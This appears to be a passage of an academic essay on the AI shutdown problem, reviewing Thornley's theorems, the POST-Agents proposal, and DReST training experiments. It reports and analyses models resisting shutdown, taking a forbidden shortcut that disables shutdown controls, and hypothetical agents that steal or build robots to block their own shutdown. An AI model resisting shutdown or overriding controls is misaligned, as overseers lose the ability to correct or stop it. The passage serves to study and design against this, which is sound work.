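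Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attribute this behaviour to unclear instructions. In their version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the shutdown in 7% of runs with the original instructions, and in 84% when told in advance to allow it. When they made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also did so when they said it would be wiped and replaced. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim the fix is robust, and they don't report results for Grok 4.

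Thorstad considers this weak evidence for catastrophic risk, because the experiment used a single harmless task and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. I agree, but the finding about instructions is only weak evidence against Thornley, because the Third Theorem does not require a survival drive. An agent that wants only to finish its maths problems can satisfy the theorem's conditions, and these models resisted when they treated finishing as the goal.

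In newer tests on more realistic work, Biyani and colleagues, who include Thornley, measured whether models obey a shutdown request once it arrives. They point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never sending one. They also varied how far into a recorded session the request came. Non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end on one set of tasks, but peaked in the middle on another. The position of the request measures neither elapsed time nor remaining work, so this does not test time horizon.

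In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models simulated office tasks with a forbidden shortcut, which in some tasks meant disabling shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs across all tasks and conditions. When there was no permitted way to finish, the rate rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. So the models responded to how useful the shortcut was, which fits Thornley's picture. But the tasks were short, and *Instrumental Choices* did not vary how much the models had to give up to take the shortcut.

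The closest thing to a test of patience is a hypothetical game in *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025). A model could take 1, 2 or 3 points, but taking 3 would bring a shutdown, whose length varied from none to the longest imaginable. Avoiding shutdown meant giving up one point. Four of the eight models took the 3 points less often as the shutdown got longer. Mikaelson and colleagues then told six of the models that this was the final round, so they had no future points to protect. The same four still reacted to the length of the shutdown. That is hard to explain as patience, although the models had no button to tamper with and no real shutdown to avoid.

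None of these studies varies how much an agent must give up to avoid shutdown, so they don't test the claim that more patient agents will give up more to affect the button. A direct test would first establish which trades of early points for later ones an agent accepts when no button is involved. It would then vary how many points the agent loses by tampering and how long it waits for the benefit, and check whether agents that accept more of the ordinary trades also give up more points to tamper.

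## How dropping Completeness blocks the theorem

Thornley's solution is to train agents with incomplete preferences. Both this proposal and the theorems go back to Thornley's entry for the AI Alignment Awards, a research contest. The Third Theorem supports the proposal, but Thornley argues for it from the Second Theorem instead. The 2024 companion essay uses a simple version of that theorem, which shows that an agent with complete preferences can only rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) cites the Second Theorem again, alongside a result by Soares and colleagues.

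The Third Theorem also weakens the case for the rival remedies, since a patient agent may sacrifice enough to get around a trained aversion to tampering, and an impatient agent is less useful. It also gives a reason to focus on whether agents make sacrifices to affect when they are shut down.

Thornley first called the idea the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, later decided that this was "a terrible name", and now calls it the POST-Agents Proposal.

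### Where the proof fails

POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. An agent satisfies it if:

1. it has a preference between many pairs of same-length trajectories, and
2. it lacks a preference between every pair of different-length trajectories.

Thornley now defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

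In the earlier example, A was ⟨6, 18, shutdown⟩, M was ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩ and B was ⟨14, 2, shutdown⟩. Patience requires the agent to prefer A to M and M to B, which POST allows because all three trajectories have the same length, ending at timestep 3. The theorem's conclusion is that the agent prefers A to S or S to B, where S is ⟨10, shutdown⟩. POST rules out both preferences because S ends one timestep earlier than the others.

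The proof fails at its first step, which uses Completeness to rule out a preferential gap between M and S. A POST-agent has that gap, and nothing about A and S follows from it.

The theorem is false without Completeness, because the agent can satisfy all the other conditions. Suppose it ranks same-length trajectories by total utility and has a preferential gap between any two trajectories of different lengths. It then satisfies Option Set Independence, Pareto Indifference and Transitivity, and it can be perfectly patient.

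The fact-finding agent example fails for a slightly different reason. A POST-agent can still prefer ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. But the example also assumed that the agent was indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, which have different lengths. Without that assumption, we can't conclude that it would give up 50 facts to avoid shutdown.

However, if a POST-agent could have either ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ or ⟨50, shutdown⟩ for certain, it would choose at random, so it would sometimes give up the 50 facts. Thornley replies that competent agents in the real world never face such a choice, because they are never certain when they will shut down. An agent that gave some shutdown time a probability of zero could not raise that probability by updating on evidence, and it would accept bets against that shutdown time on any terms. The agent's choices between lotteries are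 therefore what matter in practice.

### From POST to Neutrality

Two lotteries are same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same shutdown times, even if the probabilities differ a lot. For example, a lottery with a 99% chance of shutdown at timestep 2 and a 1% chance at timestep 3 is same-length with one with those probabilities swapped.

Thornley proves that POST, together with three further conditions that competent agents should satisfy, implies that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. The next step is a rule against costly shifts, under which an agent that lacks a preference between some options will not pay to move probability between them. In Thornley's example, a wheel picks your flavour at an ice cream shop. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Training should encourage this rule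 too, because an agent would waste its user's money by spending it to get one of two identical cups of coffee rather than the other.

Together these give Neutrality. For two same-length lotteries X and Y, the agent always chooses X over Y if it weakly prefers X to Y conditional on each possible shutdown time and prefers X conditional on at least one. Thornley called a similar condition Timestep Dominance in the companion essay.

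An example shows what Neutrality does. Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip at timestep 1 but raises its chance of still running at timestep 2, when it could make two more, from 10% to 90%.

| | Allow | Resist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total if shutdown comes at timestep 2 | 1 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) |
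| Total if shutdown comes at timestep 3 | 3 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |
| Expected total | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total of paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because choosing Allow gets it one more paperclip for any given shutdown time.

The number of paperclips the agent could make at timestep 2 makes no difference. If it could make a million, it would compare 1,000,001 with 1,000,000 and still allow shutdown. The expected-total maximiser in the previous section weighed what it would lose by tampering against the expected gain, but in a case like this one any loss above zero deters a neutral agent. Engineers therefore no longer have to work out the most the agent could gain by tampering.

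For the agent never to resist shutdown, there must always be some way of allowing it that is at least as good for the agent as resisting, conditional on each shutdown time, and better conditional on at least one. Thornley calls this condition Resisting Shutdown is Costly and thinks it almost always holds, because resisting takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could nearly always have spent on its goals. The same reasoning applies to seeking shutdown.

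### Neutral agents can still be patient

A neutral agent can give up something now for more later. Thornley imagines an agent that makes money for its user. If it chooses Exploit, it makes $1 at timestep 1 and nothing at timestep 2. If it chooses Invest, it makes nothing at timestep 1 and $3 at timestep 2. Either way, there is a 1% chance that it shuts down at timestep 2, in which case Invest makes nothing.

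Exploit is better if shutdown comes at timestep 2 ($1 against $0), and Invest is better if it comes at timestep 3 ($3 against $1). Neutrality therefore doesn't determine the choice. In Allow versus Resist, by contrast, the only benefit of the early sacrifice was a better chance of a later shutdown.

To settle cases like this one, Thornley derives a stronger condition called Neutrality+. Under Neutrality+, the agent takes each option's expected utility conditional on each shutdown time, adds these up without weighting them by the probability of each time, and chooses the option with the highest sum. Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. In the paperclip case, Allow scores 4 and Resist scores 2.

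The sums make sense only if utilities in short and long trajectories are on a common scale. Developers would set that scale by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable 50–50 lotteries, which lets them give some shutdown times more weight than others. If shutdown at timestep 3 has weight w and shutdown at timestep 2 has weight 1 − w, Exploit is worth 1 and Invest is worth 3w, so the agent invests when w is above one third. Because these weights stay fixed, an agent with w = 0.99 would still invest after learning that shutdown at timestep 2 was almost certain.

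Neutrality+ also restores Completeness over same-length lotteries, so the general fact behind the Third Theorem applies to them. This is harmless because the ranking no longer depends on how likely each shutdown time is. Paying merely to change those chances always leaves the agent with a lower-ranked lottery.

### When resisting is not costly

The argument depends on the agent having to give something up to resist shutdown, and Thornley discusses several cases where it doesn't. In one, a paperclip-making agent builds its factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its shutdown button, so it gives up nothing by blocking the button. But the agent blocks it by accident, and people can guard against this by having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

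The case is harder when the agent treats successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose that, if it resists and is still running at timestep 2, it expects to make 10 paperclips then instead of 2. Conditional on the later shutdown time, resisting gives it 10 paperclips and not resisting gives it 3. Neutrality no longer applies, and Neutrality+ with equal weights favours resisting by 10 to 4.

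Thornley replies that surviving without resisting would also be good news, since it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals. Surviving after barely trying to resist would be stronger evidence of power than surviving after a great effort. So an agent moved by such evidence should put very little effort into resisting. In Thornley's numerical example, that effort raises the agent's chance of avoiding shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%. These claims about what agents will believe are reasonable guesses, but they don't follow from POST.

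People can also make an agent sacrifice more to resist shutdown. Even a weak and patchy aversion to tampering would then help, so training wouldn't need to produce an aversion that could stop a patient agent by itself.

In a third kind of case, which Soares and colleagues had raised for other proposals, the agent commits in advance. Suppose an agent will soon receive news about its prospects. If the news is bad, it will make nothing more and shut down at timestep 4. If the news is good, it could make $3 at timestep 3, but will probably shut down before it can. The agent can now build a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown if the news is good. This increases the share of late shutdowns that follow good news, so the agent's expected total conditional on shutdown at timestep 4 rises from $2.50 to about $3.33. Its total conditional on shutdown at timestep 3 stays at $2. A neutral agent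 therefore builds the robot if building it is free.

If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't build it. But a tiny cost wouldn't deter the agent here, because with equal weights the robot is worth building at any price below about 42 cents. Engineers therefore again need to know how much the agent stands to gain. Thornley expects the problem to be small in practice, because the agent would use the cheapest method available and would probably not try to hide what it was doing.

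### Recklessness and lost performance

Neutral agents don't resist shutdown, but they also don't avoid behaviour that makes people want to shut them down. Thornley gives the example of a money-making agent that can work for $1 or steal $2 at timestep 1. If it is still running at timestep 2, it makes another $100. The chance of this is 99% if it works and 1% if it steals. Stealing gives it one more dollar conditional on either shutdown time, so it steals. Its user can then expect $3, compared with $100 if it had worked.

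Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. They need to get only POST right the first time, and can then correct the agent's other preferences as often as necessary. That is an advantage over an agent that resists correction, but it helps less if the reckless act does irreversible damage.

Thorstad makes a related objection, comparing these agents to someone who reasons that they will be better off keeping their tax money whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad applies the objection to a small game in which pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins. An ordinary agent presses it and collects every coin, while a POST-agent presses it only some of the time. We can make the POST-agent's loss as large as we like by adding coins that it can reach only in the longer game.

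Thornley had considered a similar example and denied that the agent is making a mistake. The tax-dodger would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, but a POST-agent has no such preference between a long trajectory and a short one, so it loses nothing by its own standards. This answers the charge of irrationality. Thorstad's point about performance still holds, because the user loses something when they would like the agent to give something up to keep running and it won't.

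The loss is limited to shutdown in Thornley's narrow sense, which is receiving a particular signal. A neutral robot can still take care not to be hit by a car. If the robot crosses a busy road now, it has even odds of crossing safely and earning 4 or being hit and earning nothing, so crossing is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a gap is worth 3, so the robot waits.

### Exploiting incomplete preferences

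Incomplete preferences can leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose it holds A and is offered S in exchange. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. It also has no preference between S and M, so it may then trade S for M, even though it prefers A to M. An agent that foresaw this might fill in its preferential gaps to protect itself, and it would then no longer satisfy POST.

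John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with incomplete preferences can do better by committing in advance to some swaps they would otherwise refuse, and that doing so pushes them towards complete preferences. They considered agents that keep what they have when they lack a preference, whereas Thornley's agents choose at random. Sami Petersen replied to arguments of this kind that year with a formal rule that lets an agent avoid such losses while keeping its preferences incomplete.

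Thornley's simple version of the reply is that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Having given up A, it refuses to accept M. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past choices affect present ones in this way, but an engineer only needs an agent that can do it. Neutral agents also violate Independence, a standard condition of expected utility theory, and this exposes them to another kind of exploitation. Here Thornley relies on the difficulty of an agent changing its own preferences, the resources this would take, and people noticing if it tries.

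### Training agents to satisfy POST

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train such agents. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in December 2025, and its authors revised it in May 2026. They call their method Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row without remembering earlier rounds, and earns less for choosing a length that it has already chosen often. In round i, a coin of value c earns

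λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

With λ = 0.9 and two game lengths, an agent that chose the long game in round 1 has its round 2 reward multiplied by 0.95 if it repeats that choice and by 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't remember what it chose, so it can't switch on purpose and does best by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that the policies with the highest expected reward choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible at each.

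They trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid with a button that delayed shutdown. A neutrality score measured how evenly an agent chose between lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split. This score tests POST, not the condition called Neutrality. A usefulness score measured the share of available coins the agent collected at the length it chose. In the main grid, DReST agents scored 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness, while agents trained with ordinary rewards scored 0.20 and 0.94. The method also tolerated some error in m. With one coin worth 1 and another worth anything from 0.1 to 10, neutrality stayed above 0.5, although a score of 0.5 means choosing one length about 89% of the time.

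These agents were tested only on their training grids. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 variants of designs they had never seen. Neutrality was about 0.75 with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with another. Usefulness was 11% and 18% higher, respectively, than for agents trained with ordinary rewards, perhaps because choosing at random made the networks less likely to memorise their training grids.

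The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also tests Neutrality itself, in two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DReST training used multiple-choice questions whose outcomes were certain. The test questions then let the models accept lower scores to make a later shutdown more likely. In one, a model is writing a speech and has a 60% chance of an early shutdown. It scores 4 if shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. It can cut that chance to 30%, but its scores then fall to 3 and 8. Doing so raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score conditional on each shutdown time, as in Allow versus Resist.

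| Model | Average probability of paying | Questions where paying was the likeliest answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen before DReST | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen after DReST | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| Llama before DReST | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

This is good evidence that training on POST carries over to some extent. But Neutrality requires an agent never to pay, and the trained Qwen model would pay about three times in ten if it sampled its answers from these probabilities. Llama may also have learned something cruder than Neutrality because, unlike Qwen, it became reluctant to affect shutdown even when doing so improved its score conditional on every shutdown time.

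The results are averages over 500 questions, so they don't show whether a model pays more readily when it has more to gain, which is the worry the Third Theorem raises. The models only chose between written options. None faced a real shutdown, or had first learned a harmful goal that would give it a reason to resist one. None of the tests included a choice like Exploit versus Invest, so it is still unknown whether DReST training leaves an agent patient enough for long projects. Cullen and colleagues plan to try the method on agents that operate computers and websites, and to measure usefulness without fixing the trajectory length.
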